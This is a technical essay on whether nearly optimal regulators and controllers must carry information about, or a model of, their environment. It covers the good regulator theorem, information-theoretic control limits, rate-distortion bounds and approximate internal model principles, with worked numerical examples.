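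Regulators halfway between the two rules do much worse. One that tossed a coin each morning would have an entropy about one bit above the minimum. The ε-optimal set for ε = 0.01 therefore has two separate parts, one around each constant rule, much like the ε-optimal set of the loss x²/(1 + x⁴). If the shares of sunny and calm days were closer to equal, g would be even smaller, so no single rate works for every task.

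A small g also makes the optimal map sensitive to the system's statistics. Conant and Ashby remark that the map will change appropriately if the statistics change slowly, but it can still change abruptly. If the share of sunny days fell from 70.1 to 69.9 per cent while the share of calm days stayed at 70.0, the optimal regulator would switch from shutting the vents every day to opening them every day.

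Opening the vents every day is still a deterministic function of the weather, so the theorem's literal conclusion holds for this regulator too. That conclusion has a tolerant version that does not involve g. Suppose that in a state with probability p, the regulator produces one outcome with probability 1 − v and another with probability v, where v is at most one half. Consider two other regulators that always produce one or the other of these outcomes in that state and otherwise behave identically. Neither can have an entropy below H*, and the original regulator's distribution of outcomes is a mixture of theirs. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a lower bound on how much entropy the mixing adds, and from this it follows that

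v(1 − v) ≤ 0.35 ε/p².

For a state that occurs half the time, a performance gap of 0.01 bits limits v to about 1.4 per cent. A nearly optimal regulator is therefore nearly deterministic in its effects, at least in common states, but the map it follows may be nothing like the optimal one.

### Regulators that see only part of the system

Most regulators cannot observe the full state of what they regulate. Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator an observation X from which it can infer only probabilities for S, and changes its goal from low entropy to high expected utility, so that it matters which outcomes occur. The regulator faces the same decision problem after any two observations that give the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities for S. The action of the simplest optimal regulator therefore depends only on the posterior.

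Wentworth was unsure whether the same result held for entropy. A regulator that maximizes expected utility can find the best action for each observation separately, but one that minimizes entropy cannot. For example, if the room is always at 18 °C after one observation and always at 22 °C after another, the temperature has zero entropy given either observation but not overall.

Harwood proved that the result holds even if the outcome is partly random given the state and the action. If the regulator mixes two actions after observation x, and its responses to all other observations are held fixed, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions that each action would produce alone. Because entropy is concave, at least one of the two actions used alone gives lower entropy than the mixture, unless the two distributions are identical and the randomness serves no purpose.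 A similar argument shows that the regulator has no reason to respond differently to two observations with the same posterior.

The derivation of the ε/g bound uses only concavity, so the bound also holds in Harwood's setting, where the maps are from observations to actions rather than from states to actions. Harwood notes that a constant map can qualify in this setting too.

Another post, *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, argues that results of this kind are close to trivial. To choose well, a regulator needs only the expected utility of each course of action, which may require far less than a model of the environment. A commenter, evidently Wentworth, fully agrees about the original theorem and partly agrees about Wentworth's own version. The objection seems right for a regulator with a single fixed task, but it is weaker when the regulator must gather information before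 it knows what the task will be.

### When a later signal selects the task

Wentworth's two-stage theorem, introduced earlier, covers that case. The regulator stores the smallest summary M of its observation X that allows optimal performance. It then receives a second signal Y, which selects the task, and must act on M and Y alone.

If two observations give the same posterior, the same responses are best in every task, so M takes the same value for both. If they give different posteriors, and the best responses differ in at least one possible task, M must take different values. So if every pair of different posteriors has such a task, the possible values of M correspond one-to-one with the possible posteriors, and the full posterior can be recovered from M, though M may encode it in any form.

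This is a demanding requirement. A regulator that stores an evening forecast would have to distinguish a 50 per cent chance of frost from a 50.01 per cent chance if any possible task depended on the difference. A nearly optimal regulator can be less precise. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that two posteriors P and Q are at total variation distance d, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most d. The expected utility of any action then also differs by at most d between them. Let a be the best action under P, let b be the best action under Q, and write U_P and U_Q for expected utility under each. If the regulator takes action b in both cases, then

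U_P(b) ≥ U_Q(b) − d ≥ U_Q(a) − d ≥ U_P(a) − 2d.

Treating the two beliefs alike therefore lowers the expected payoff by at most 2d. The loss can be this large, for example in a bet on whether there will be frost that pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the chance of frost is 50 per cent under Q, betting against frost is as good as betting on it. If the chance is 51 per cent under P, betting against frost wins 49 per cent of the time and betting on it wins 51 per cent, so a distance of 0.01 between the beliefs lowers the expected payoff by 0.02.

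A regulator could therefore store the chance of frost in the 50-state memory described earlier, which is never wrong by more than 0.01, and lose at most 0.02 in any task by acting on the stored value. The exact theorem could require a separate memory state for every possible forecast. (How many bits a nearly optimal regulator needs is a question with its own theory.)

A regulator can also merge very different beliefs and remain nearly optimal. The exact theorem requires only that some possible task separates each pair of posteriors, however rarely that task comes up. Suppose a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of frost call for different responses only in a task that arises once in a thousand occasions. If losses range from 0 to 1, merging these beliefs raises the average loss by at most 0.001. A useful version of the theorem for nearly optimal regulators must therefore assume that the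 tasks which separate beliefs are reasonably common, and that wrong responses to them cause large losses.

### Published results that tolerate imperfection

Nayebi makes assumptions of this kind in a theorem about bets. An agent bets for or against an event, and the margin m is how far the event's probability is from one half. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its normalized regret is exactly

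w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When the event has a 75 per cent chance, an agent with a regret of 0.05 makes the worse bet 7.5 per cent of the time. When the event has a 51 per cent chance, even an agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of only 0.039, so a regret below 0.05 is compatible with any way of betting. The margin has much the same role here as g has for the entropy of outcomes.

Nayebi also deals with the constant policies that make the good regulator theorem trivial, by requiring the tests to include a minimum share of clearly likely events and a minimum share of clearly unlikely ones, so an agent that always gives the same answer cannot do well. Nayebi uses the same identity to derive a minimum regret for agents whose memory merges histories that call for opposite bets. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies memory in agents that are not told which task they face.

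Other results don't assume optimality. Virgo and colleagues judge a regulator by whether its outcomes fall within a set of good ones, a criterion that Conant and Ashby set aside. A regulator that keeps outcomes steady but bad therefore doesn't count as good. Because the models in their theorem may be trivial, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model.

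Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, counts a regulator as good if it makes the record of outcomes more compressible than it would be with the regulator switched off. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest program that prints the record, and let M be the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Ruffini starts from a prior that halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description. Given the record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is then at most

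C × 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant that depends on the programming language. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of the improvement therefore halves the limit on that pair's probability. An ordinary on/off thermostat can qualify as good, although its temperature never settles.

No program can calculate these shortest descriptions in general, so Ruffini suggests estimating them with standard compression software. Ruffini also concludes that regulators that share little information with the world are very improbable as a group. This does not follow from the limit on each pair's probability alone, because many improbable pairs could together have a substantial probability.

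## How much information about its environment must a nearly optimal controller carry?

A memory with 50 states holds fewer than six bits, which is enough for a nearly optimal frost forecaster, although an exactly optimal one might need a separate state for every possible forecast. Information theory sets lower limits on such savings. Its basic measure is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols,

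I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X|C),

where H(X|C) is the average entropy of X that remains once C is known. If a heater setting reveals which of four equally likely kinds of weather is outside, the setting and the weather share two bits. If it reveals only whether the weather is one of the two colder kinds, they share one.

### Touchette and Lloyd's inequality

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system. The system starts in state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system moves to a new state X′. An open-loop controller acts without any information about the state, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller measures the state first. They proved that each bit of information buys at most one extra bit of entropy reduction:

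H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve.

A later proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) considers the occasions when the controller takes a particular action, c. On those occasions it acts exactly like an open-loop controller that always takes c, so the system's entropy cannot fall by more than B. Averaging over all actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B. Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty about the final state on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), and the inequality follows.

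The inequality also covers imperfect controllers, because its proof does not assume that the controller is optimal. If the best possible controller removes R bits of entropy and another removes R − ε, the second must have at least R − B − ε bits of information about the state. This minimum falls by only one bit for each bit of lost performance, whatever the task.

One example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller tries to turn it off, and can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action reduces entropy by itself, so B is zero. If the controller's sensor misreads the switch 1 per cent of the time, the switch ends up on 1 per cent of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, and the sensor supplies exactly the 0.92 bits of information that the inequality requires.

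Other controllers have more information than their performance requires. Touchette and Lloyd describe one that tries to bring a quantity to zero by subtracting a noisy reading of it. If the quantity and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the reading carries half a bit of information about the quantity. Subtracting the whole reading removes no entropy, because it leaves only the noise, which varies as much as the quantity did. Subtracting half the reading removes half a bit of entropy, the most that the inequality allows.

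A controller may need information just to keep a system's entropy from growing. In a chaotic system, every available action may at least double the range of possible states, so that B is −1 or lower. The controller then needs at least one bit of new information at each step to prevent this growth.

### The open-loop baseline

The baseline B is the best open-loop entropy reduction from any starting distribution, including ones that never occur in practice. Using only the actual starting distribution is not enough, as an example shows. Suppose a system has 16 equally likely states, and so four bits of entropy, and the controller has two actions. The first action sends states 1 to 8 to state 1, but scatters states 9 to 16 evenly over states 2 to 16. The second does the same with the two groups swapped. With just one bit of information, which group the state is in, the controller can always bring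 the system to state 1 and remove all four bits of entropy.

The correct baseline for the inequality is three bits, because an open-loop controller can remove three bits when the system is equally likely to start in any of the first eight states. The inequality then correctly requires one bit of information. An open-loop controller removes only 1.05 bits from this starting distribution, and using that figure as the baseline would incorrectly require 2.95 bits.

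Such a generous baseline can also make the inequality uninformative. If a greenhouse had a cooling unit that always brought it to 5 °C, open-loop control could remove all the entropy from any starting distribution. The inequality would then require no information of any controller, even one that kept the greenhouse at 20 °C by responding to the weather. As with the good regulator theorem, the underlying problem is that low entropy does not guarantee a good outcome. Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis to general convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

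### Matching one of 16 states

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, instead finds the least information that one variable must carry about another to keep the average loss within a given limit. *Deciding What to Learn* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2021) describes earlier work by Russo and Van Roy that took the loss to be an agent's expected regret. The minimum is then the least information about the environment that the agent's action must carry to keep expected regret within the limit. As the permitted regret rises from zero, this minimum falls, quickly at first and then more slowly.

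For example, suppose a controller must match its action to one of 16 equally likely states, and its probability of error is at most D. Write h(D) for the entropy of an event with probability D. The action must carry at least

log₂ 16 − h(D) − D log₂ 15 bits,

as long as D is no more than 15/16, the error rate of a blind guess. To see why, imagine trying to work out the state from the action. There is uncertainty about whether the action is correct, which amounts to at most h(D) bits. If it is wrong, which happens with probability D, there are 15 other states to choose from, which adds at most log₂ 15 bits. Subtracting both terms from the original four bits gives the bound. A controller whose errors are equally likely in every state, and spread evenly over the 15 wrong actions, achieves it exactly.

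| Probability of error | Least information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 bits |
| 0.1% | 3.98 bits |
| 1% | 3.88 bits |
| 10% | 3.14 bits |
| 50% | 1.05 bits |

A controller that is right 99 per cent of the time therefore needs 97 per cent of the information that a perfect one needs. Allowing errors 1 per cent of the time reduces the four-bit requirement by 0.12 bits, three times the 0.04 bits that a proportional reduction would give.

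This is because one can't tell from the actions which of them are wrong. Over 100 occasions, reconstructing all the states from the actions would take about eight more bits on average to locate the errors and another four to correct them. The number of bits needed to locate each error grows without limit as errors become rarer, so the curve is infinitely steep at D = 0. As D approaches 0, the information saved shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to D log(1/D), slightly slower than linearly.

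### When different actions are almost as good

In the matching task, every wrong action fails completely. Accepting near-optimal performance reduces the information a controller must carry by much more when some wrong actions are almost as good as the right one.

*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) shows that an exactly optimal system can treat two situations alike only if the same action is optimal in both. In one example, a system can act on a belief immediately or verify it first. Acting yields 0.50 if the evidence has a clean source and −0.10 if the source is fragile, while verifying yields 0.35 in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the optimal system needs one bit to distinguish them. But a system that always verifies averages only 0.075 less than the optimum, so a system allowed to fall that far short needs no information about the source.

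Suppose that the 16 states in the matching task correspond to 16 positions of a dial, and that the loss is 0.01 for each position by which the controller misses. A perfect controller still needs four bits. But a controller that may miss by one position can use just positions 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 16, so its action need carry only about 2.5 bits. Its loss never exceeds 0.01, whereas an average loss of 0.01 in the original task required 3.88 bits.

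Finding the smallest set of actions that includes an acceptable one for every state is a covering problem. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies this problem for AI agents with limited memory. Two or more histories can share a memory state at a loss of at most ε exactly when a single action is within ε of the best for all of them. If no two histories in a set can share a memory state, the agent needs at least as many memory states as there are histories in the set. For the dial, no two of positions 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 share an acceptable setting, so six memory states are necessary as well as sufficient.

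In most cases, it is harder than in the dial example to find how much memory is enough. Any two of three histories may share a suitable action even when no single action suits all three. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves that deciding whether a given number of memory states suffices is NP-complete, meaning it is one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, apply the same approach to tasks with many steps, looking for the simplest model of the environment that keeps an agent's shortfall within a chosen limit. In their example, the environment has many components, and the nth adds at most 1/n to the reward at each step. With 1,000 components, an agent that ignored the last 100 would lose at most about 1.4 per cent of the maximum possible reward, whereas an exactly optimal agent might have to account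 for all 1,000.

### The information in an optimal policy

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that in an environment with n states and m actions, an optimal policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 20 bits. The result applies to tasks with many steps and assumes that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely in advance. The agent sees the current state and follows a deterministic policy without memory. Its reward depends only on the state, and at least two states have different rewards.

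The proof groups environments by their optimal policy. There are mⁿ policies, since each assigns one of m actions to each of n states. Almost every environment has only one optimal policy. The difference in performance between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because for any two policies there is an environment in which one does better.

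Second, each policy is optimal in an equal volume of environments. Given any two policies and an environment where the first is optimal, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they differ produces an environment where the second is optimal. This swap preserves volume, so the policies divide the space of environments into mⁿ equal parts. Learning which part contains the true environment provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

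No deterministic policy of this kind could carry more information, because there are only mⁿ of them. The theorem also holds for any other prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. But if one action were known in advance to be usually the best, an optimal policy that chose it would reveal less information.

### The open case of nearly optimal policies

Harwood and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for policies within δ of the best performance. Several such policies may exist for the same environment, so the sets of environments in which each policy qualifies can overlap, and the amount of information depends on which qualifying policy the agent follows. Finding the minimum is again a covering problem. If a set of K policies includes a nearly optimal one for every environment, an agent needs at most log₂ K bits.

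Any bound must depend on the rewards. If they all lie between 0.500 and 0.501, every policy's average reward is within 0.001 of the best, so an agent allowed that shortfall needs no information about the environment. An optimal policy for the same rewards still carries n log₂ m bits.

For fixed rewards, a tolerant version does follow from the exact theorem. Let q be the share of states in which the agent's action differs from the optimal one, averaged over environments. Because all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be optimal, the best action in one state gives no information about the best action in another. The argument for the 16-state task therefore applies to each state separately, and the agent's policy must carry at least

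n × (log₂ m − h(q) − q log₂(m − 1)) bits,

provided that q is no more than (m − 1)/m. With 10 states, 4 actions and a q of 5 per cent, this is about 16.3 bits, compared with 20 for an optimal policy. As δ tends to zero, so does q, because in almost every environment the second-best policy is worse than the best by some positive amount.

The rate at which q falls is hard to find in general but easy to find in a very small case. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state and acts once. It receives 0.75 if it ends in the better state and 0.25 otherwise. A wrong action in one starting state lowers the expected reward by a quarter of the difference between the two actions' chances of reaching the better state. For each starting state, this loss is at most 0.01 in 7.8 per cent of environments, so a policy within δ = 0.01 of the best has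 a q of at most 7.8 per cent. It must carry at least 1.2 bits, compared with 2 bits for an optimal policy. If δ is 0.001, the minimum is 1.87 bits.

The same δ may permit a much larger q in larger environments, because an agent may rarely visit many of the states, and its choices there then have little effect on its performance.

### The form of the information

All these bounds apply to the number of bits a controller carries and don't restrict how it stores or uses them. In the 16-state task, one controller might have a sensor wired directly to 16 switches, while another might infer the state from a detailed simulation of the system. If both always choose correctly, each controller's actions carry four bits about the state. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about the form of an internal world model.

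The required information is also not enough to give a world model in the sense of estimated transition probabilities. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 independent transition probabilities, and an optimal policy for one set of rewards carries only 20 bits about them in total. An observer who knows the rewards and the policy learns which action is best in each state, but not how likely that action is to lead to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues' method for recovering the probabilities requires an agent that is competent at many different goals.

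## Must a controller that nearly cancels a disturbance contain a model of it?

A controller that nearly cancels a disturbance need not contain a model of it. The proportional thermostat with a gain of 99 has no memory, yet it cancels 99 per cent of a cold spell's effect. But if a controller's gains have known limits, a version of the internal model principle applies to near-cancellation, and the controller must contain something close to a generator of the disturbance. This result restricts the form of what the controller contains, whereas bounds on mutual information restrict only the amount of information.

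### The exact theorems and their side conditions

Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version of the internal model principle in the mid-1970s, for linear systems. They consider a plant (the thing under control), a controller, and an exosystem that generates the disturbance or the target signal. For a constant disturbance, the exosystem is a quantity that never changes. For a sine wave, it is an undamped oscillator. In Wonham's summary, if the error settles to zero and still does so after small changes in the plant, then the controller uses feedback from the error and contains a model of the exosystem.

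The condition about small changes excludes controllers that succeed by exact calculation. Suppose the plant is

x' = −x + u + d,

where x is the error, x' its rate of change, u the controller's output and d the disturbance. Without control, a constant disturbance makes x settle at d. A controller with a sensor for d can set u = −d, which brings x to zero without feedback or any generator of d. But if the actuator delivers 1.01u instead of u, x settles at −0.01d. The exact theorem does not cover this controller, because it fails after an arbitrarily small change in the plant. It nevertheless stays within 1 per cent of perfection for every actuator that is accurate to 1 per cent.

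Wonham's elementary proof generalizes the argument for the thermostat's integrator. He assumes that the controller receives outside input only when the error is not zero, so the controller's own dynamics must generate the right signal while tracking is perfect. If a small error remains, the controller keeps receiving input and the argument no longer applies. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) also assumes that the controller becomes autonomous, and acknowledges that many control strategies violate this assumption. Wonham suggests that metric refinements of his framework should work, but doesn't develop one.

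Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, drops the requirement about changes in the plant, which is hard to test in a living cell. Some extra condition is still necessary, because a system whose output is zero whatever the disturbance, such as the plant with u = −d, need not contain anything that generates the disturbance. Sontag's condition is signal detection, which requires a sudden change in the disturbance to show up in the output before the system cancels it. Formally, the system must have a relative degree r, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the disturbance appears in the formula. If the controller's only input is x, the plant above has r = 1, because d appears directly in x'. With u = −d, the disturbance never appears, so the system has no relative degree.

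For linear systems, Sontag's proof is short and algebraic. The output's response to the disturbance is a ratio of polynomials, p(s)/q(s), and setting s = iω gives the response at frequency ω. Dividing q by p gives q = ap + b, where b is the remainder, so the system behaves like a block with response 1/a and a feedback path with response b/p. If the system cancels frequency ω exactly, p(iω) = 0, so the feedback path has infinite gain at ω and can generate that frequency by itself.

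Three controllers for the example plant show what happens to this argument when cancellation is inexact:

| Controller | Response x/d | Settled error for constant d | Sontag's feedback path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, u = −99x | 1/(s + 100) | 1% of d | None |
| Leaky integrator, u = −z with z' = x − 0.01z | (s + 0.01)/(s² + 1.01s + 1.01) | 0.99% of d | 1/(s + 0.01), a leaky integrator |
| Integrator, u = −z with z' = x | s/(s² + s + 1) | 0 | 1/s, an integrator |

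The leaky integrator has almost the structure the exact theorem requires. The proportional controller performs equally well on a constant disturbance, but its numerator is 1, so the division leaves no remainder and there is no feedback path to interpret as a model.

### How much gain near-cancellation requires

One thing that every linear feedback controller needs in order to nearly cancel a disturbance is a high loop gain. The loop gain L at a given frequency is the factor by which a signal grows on one trip around the loop of plant and controller. It is a complex number, since the signal's phase can also change. Feedback shrinks the effect of the disturbance to a fraction 1/|1 + L| of what it would be without control. If this fraction is at most ε, then |1 + L| is at least 1/ε, and since |1 + L| cannot exceed 1 + |L|,

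|L| ≥ 1/ε − 1.

Cancelling 99 per cent of a disturbance therefore requires a loop gain of at least 99 at the disturbance's frequency, and cancelling 99.9 per cent requires at least 999.

Exactly cancelling a disturbance requires infinite loop gain at its frequency. If the plant's gain is finite there, the controller's must be infinite. A linear controller with finitely many states has infinite gain only at frequencies where it can sustain an oscillation (or, at zero frequency, a constant value) forever without input. The controller therefore contains an internal model of the disturbance, and the exact theorem is the limiting case of the bound.

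At any positive ε, the bound constrains the controller's loop gain but not its memory. The proportional controller's loop gain is 99 for a constant disturbance and about 70 for one with a frequency of 1 radian per unit of time. The leaky integrator's loop gain is 100 for a constant disturbance but only about 0.7 at a frequency of 1. Wonham notes that engineers understood this trade-off by the 1930s. Feedback alone needs high loop gain to reduce the error, whereas adding an internal model brings the error to zero with only moderate average gain.

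### A tolerant theorem for controllers with limited gain

A tolerant theorem follows if the controller can have high gain only by storing something. Suppose a linear controller consists of a proportional part with gain at most k and several separate modes. A mode is a component that, without input, oscillates at some frequency (possibly zero) while decaying at some rate. For a disturbance of frequency ω, let a mode's distance from a perfect generator be

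√((its frequency − ω)² + (its decay rate)²),

and let the structural error η be the distance of the nearest mode. The distance is zero only for an undamped mode at exactly the right frequency.

Each mode has a strength, which is how strongly the error drives it multiplied by how strongly it drives the controller's output. At frequency ω, a mode contributes a gain equal to its strength divided by its distance. If the strengths add up to at most M, the controller's gain at ω is therefore at most k + M/η. Let G be the gain the controller needs at that frequency, which is 1/ε − 1 divided by the gain of the plant. Then, provided that G exceeds k,

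η ≤ M/(G − k).

For a constant disturbance with ε = 0.01, k = 9 and M = 1, the controller must therefore have a mode within 1/90 of a perfect integrator. The thermostat theorem, a special case of this one, gives the same limit on the leak rate. For a disturbance of frequency 1, the example plant has a gain of 0.71, so G is 140 and some mode must lie within about 0.008 of an undamped oscillator of frequency 1. The degradation rate is approximately linear when ε is small.

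The limits on k and M are both necessary. The proportional controller would be a counterexample if k were unlimited, and the controller u = −z with z' = 1000x − 10z would be one if M were. This second controller cancels 99 per cent of a constant disturbance, although it loses more than 99 per cent of any stored value within half a unit of time.

### Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias's theorem

In *An approximate internal model principle* (2008), Andrews, Sontag and Iglesias proved a version of the principle that allows imperfect cancellation and also covers nonlinear systems. They were interested in living cells, such as bacteria that adapt to changes in a chemical's concentration but may not adapt perfectly.

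Their theorem applies to a family of systems, one for each value of a small parameter ε:

x' = f(x, ε) + d g(x, ε), y = h(x, ε).

Here x is the whole internal state, d the disturbance and y the output, which should be near zero. The functions f, g and h are smooth in both x and ε. The exosystem keeps returning close to its earlier states, as constants and sine waves do. The theorem has two main hypotheses:

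- **Detection.** The relative degree r exists and is the same for every ε.
- **Approximate adaptation.** For every disturbance in the class, the output and its first r derivatives are eventually of order ε, meaning at most some constant times ε.

The system therefore contains an approximate internal model. This is a subsystem whose only input is y, and its state determines the disturbance to within order ε while y is of order ε.

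The first step of the proof is to find, for each disturbance, a starting state from which the output and its derivatives are of order ε at all times, not just eventually. The long-run behaviour of the combined system includes such a state because the exosystem keeps returning near its initial state.

A change of coordinates then splits the system's state into z₁, which contains the output and its first r − 1 derivatives, and z₂, which contains everything else. Under technical assumptions that always hold for linear systems, the disturbance acts directly only on z₁, and the only input to z₂ is the output.

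In these coordinates, the r-th derivative of the output has the form b(z₁, z₂) + a(z₁, z₂)d. Detection ensures that a is never zero, so we can solve for d. Since z₁ and the r-th derivative are both of order ε, setting them to zero changes the solution only by order ε. The disturbance is therefore approximately −b(0, z₂)/a(0, z₂), which depends only on z₂.

For the leaky integrator with leak rate ε, the plant equation gives d = z + x + x'. Once the system has settled under a constant disturbance d, x' is zero and x is about εd, so the stored value z matches d with a relative error of about ε.

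This approximate internal model still needs a small input, because its stored value would leak away if someone held x at exactly zero.

### What the hypotheses leave out

A bound "of order ε" includes an unspecified constant, and the theorem doesn't specify how small ε must be before the bound applies. An engineer with a single device that cancels 99 per cent of a disturbance therefore can't tell whether the bound on the internal model's error is 1 per cent or 1,000 per cent. The device could also belong to many different families.

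The same calculation can give explicit constants for a single device. Suppose the controller for the example plant has proportional gain k, and let m be the rest of the correction, which comes from memory. Then x' = −(1 + k)x − m + d, so once everything has settled, m = d − (1 + k)x. If x is at most εd, the memory supplies at least a fraction 1 − (1 + k)ε of the correction needed to cancel d. For ε = 0.01:

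| Proportional gain | Least share of the correction that memory supplies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 | 0% |

The general theorem does not cover high-gain controllers without memory, which can nearly cancel a disturbance without containing a model of it. With gain 1/ε − 1, the example plant satisfies x' = −x/ε + d. The error settles at εd, the disturbance appears directly in x', and there is no second state that could serve as a model. The theorem excludes this family because the coefficient 1/ε is infinite at ε = 0, so the equation is not smooth in ε. Measuring time in units of ε gives the smooth equation x' = −x + εd, but the disturbance then has no effect at ε = 0, so the detection condition fails. The same condition excludes the controller that measures d and cancels it with a relative error of ε, since the effect of d on x' also vanishes at ε = 0.

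Adaptive high-gain control is harder to exclude. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, describe a controller that sets u = −kx and increases k whenever |x| exceeds a chosen tolerance λ, according to

k' = |x| × max(|x| − λ, 0).

For a class of simple linear plants, the error provably approaches the range from −λ to λ under any bounded disturbance, while k settles at a finite value. The designer needs to know which direction control pushes the plant, but not the plant's other parameters or anything about the form of the disturbance.

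If we set λ = ε and smooth the corner in the formula for k', the equations are smooth even at ε = 0 and the relative degree is always 1. If the disturbance is a sine wave, the error and its derivative are eventually of order ε. But the only state other than x is k, which settles at a constant and so cannot reproduce a sine wave. Andrews and colleagues' proof fails for this family because k grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so kx is not small even though x is. The theorem must therefore also assume that the system's states stay within a fixed bounded region as ε shrinks.

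If an adaptive controller of this kind is designed to reach zero error, its gain may never stop growing. In an example by Berger and colleagues, the disturbance tends to 3 and the gain grows at a rate equal to the square of the error. The error falls to 0.1 after 999 units of time, when the gain is 27, and the gain has reached 297 by the time the error is 0.01. They consider this growth impractical and recommend accepting a small error. *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models* (2023) seeks zero error by adding an internal model of a known target signal to a controller with adjustable gain.

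Whether a real controller must contain a model therefore depends on how high its gain can be. Bin, Bernard and Marconi (2020), in *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models*, list the drawbacks of high gain as large temporary swings, amplified noise and overly forceful reactions to disturbances. With a proportional gain of 99, for example, a sensor error of 0.1 changes the controller's output by 9.9. An engineer who knows how noisy the sensor is and how much the controller's output fluctuates may be able to set an upper limit on the gain k without inspecting the controller's internals.

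### A model with slightly the wrong frequency

An integrator can cancel a constant disturbance of any size without calibration because a constant has no frequency to match, whereas an oscillator must be tuned to the disturbance's frequency. Bin and Marconi (2018) point out in *The Chicken-Egg Dilemma and the Robustness Issue in Nonlinear Output Regulation* that slight errors in the model of the exosystem prevent exact regulation, even for a linear plant whose parameters are perfectly known.

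The loss is gradual, however. Suppose the controller for the example plant contains an undamped oscillator of frequency 1, with total strength M = 1 and no proportional part. It cancels a disturbance of frequency 1 completely. If the disturbance is slightly faster, part of it remains:

| Frequency of the disturbance | Share left uncancelled |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.28% |
| 1.01 | 2.9% |
| 1.1 | 35% |

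When the mismatch is small, the share of the disturbance that remains is nearly proportional to it. A memoryless controller would need a gain of about 48 to do as well at a frequency of 1.01. So a slightly mistuned model can be very useful, even though the exact theorem doesn't apply to the controller that contains it.

Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, argue that exact generators of complicated signals require unrealistic calibration, and that in a variable environment there may be no true parameter value to calibrate to. They propose regulating events instead of whole trajectories, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through the vertical. This is a weaker requirement, because many trajectories share the same sequence of events. They say that no theory of event regulation exists yet, so it is unclear what success at such a task would imply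 about a controller's internal structure.

### Nonlinear plants and the case for approximate regulation

A linear plant responds to a sine wave with a sine wave of the same frequency, which is why a model of the exosystem is enough. A nonlinear plant can add other frequencies, as squaring a sine wave produces a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. A controller may therefore have to generate frequencies that the disturbance doesn't contain.

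In an example by Bin and Marconi, the disturbance is a single sine wave, but the control signal needed for zero error can be chaotic. The plant contains a lightly damped oscillator with a small cubic term. The controller must match this oscillator's position, which can vary chaotically under the sine wave if the starting values are large enough. An exact internal model must therefore reproduce part of the plant as well as the exosystem. Without the cubic term, an oscillator at the disturbance's frequency is enough.

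Adding more oscillators can reduce the error when the disturbance has a known period. *Approximate Regulation for Nonlinear Systems in Presence of Periodic Disturbances* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2015) describes a controller that feeds the error into an integrator and L oscillators, which are tuned to the first L multiples of the disturbance's basic frequency. An undamped oscillator driven at its own frequency swings more and more widely, so if the whole system settles into a periodic motion, the error cannot contain any of the oscillators' frequencies.

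Only higher frequencies remain in the error, and these must be weak if the error cannot change quickly. If the error changes at a rate of at most R and the period is T, its root-mean-square size is at most

RT/(2π(L + 1)).

With R = 1 and T = 1, 16 oscillators are enough for an error of 0.01 and 160 for an error of 0.001. In a simulation, the peak error fell from 0.2351 without oscillators to 0.0740 with one and 0.0049 with five.

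The guarantee holds only for sufficiently small disturbances. Astolfi and colleagues do not know how the permitted size depends on L. Their mathematical arguments suggest that it shrinks as L grows, but their simulations do not confirm this. The result gives a sufficient number of oscillators but does not show that this many are necessary.

For some nonlinear problems, no smooth controller with finitely many states can keep the error at zero after every small change in the plant. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020) proves this with the plant x' = w + u, where w is a sine wave. A small nonlinear change in how w affects the plant can add any sufficiently weak mixture of a constant and N harmonics. A smooth system that can generate all these mixtures exactly needs at least 2N + 1 states, one for the constant and two for each harmonic.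 N can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed number of states is enough.

They conclude that approximate regulation is the right aim for uncertain nonlinear systems. They also point out that building a controller with discontinuities or infinitely many states, which might escape the theorem, may require approximations that bring the error back. For problems like this one, a theorem that assumes robustly zero error does not apply to any smooth controller with finitely many states, so only a theorem that tolerates some error could be informative.

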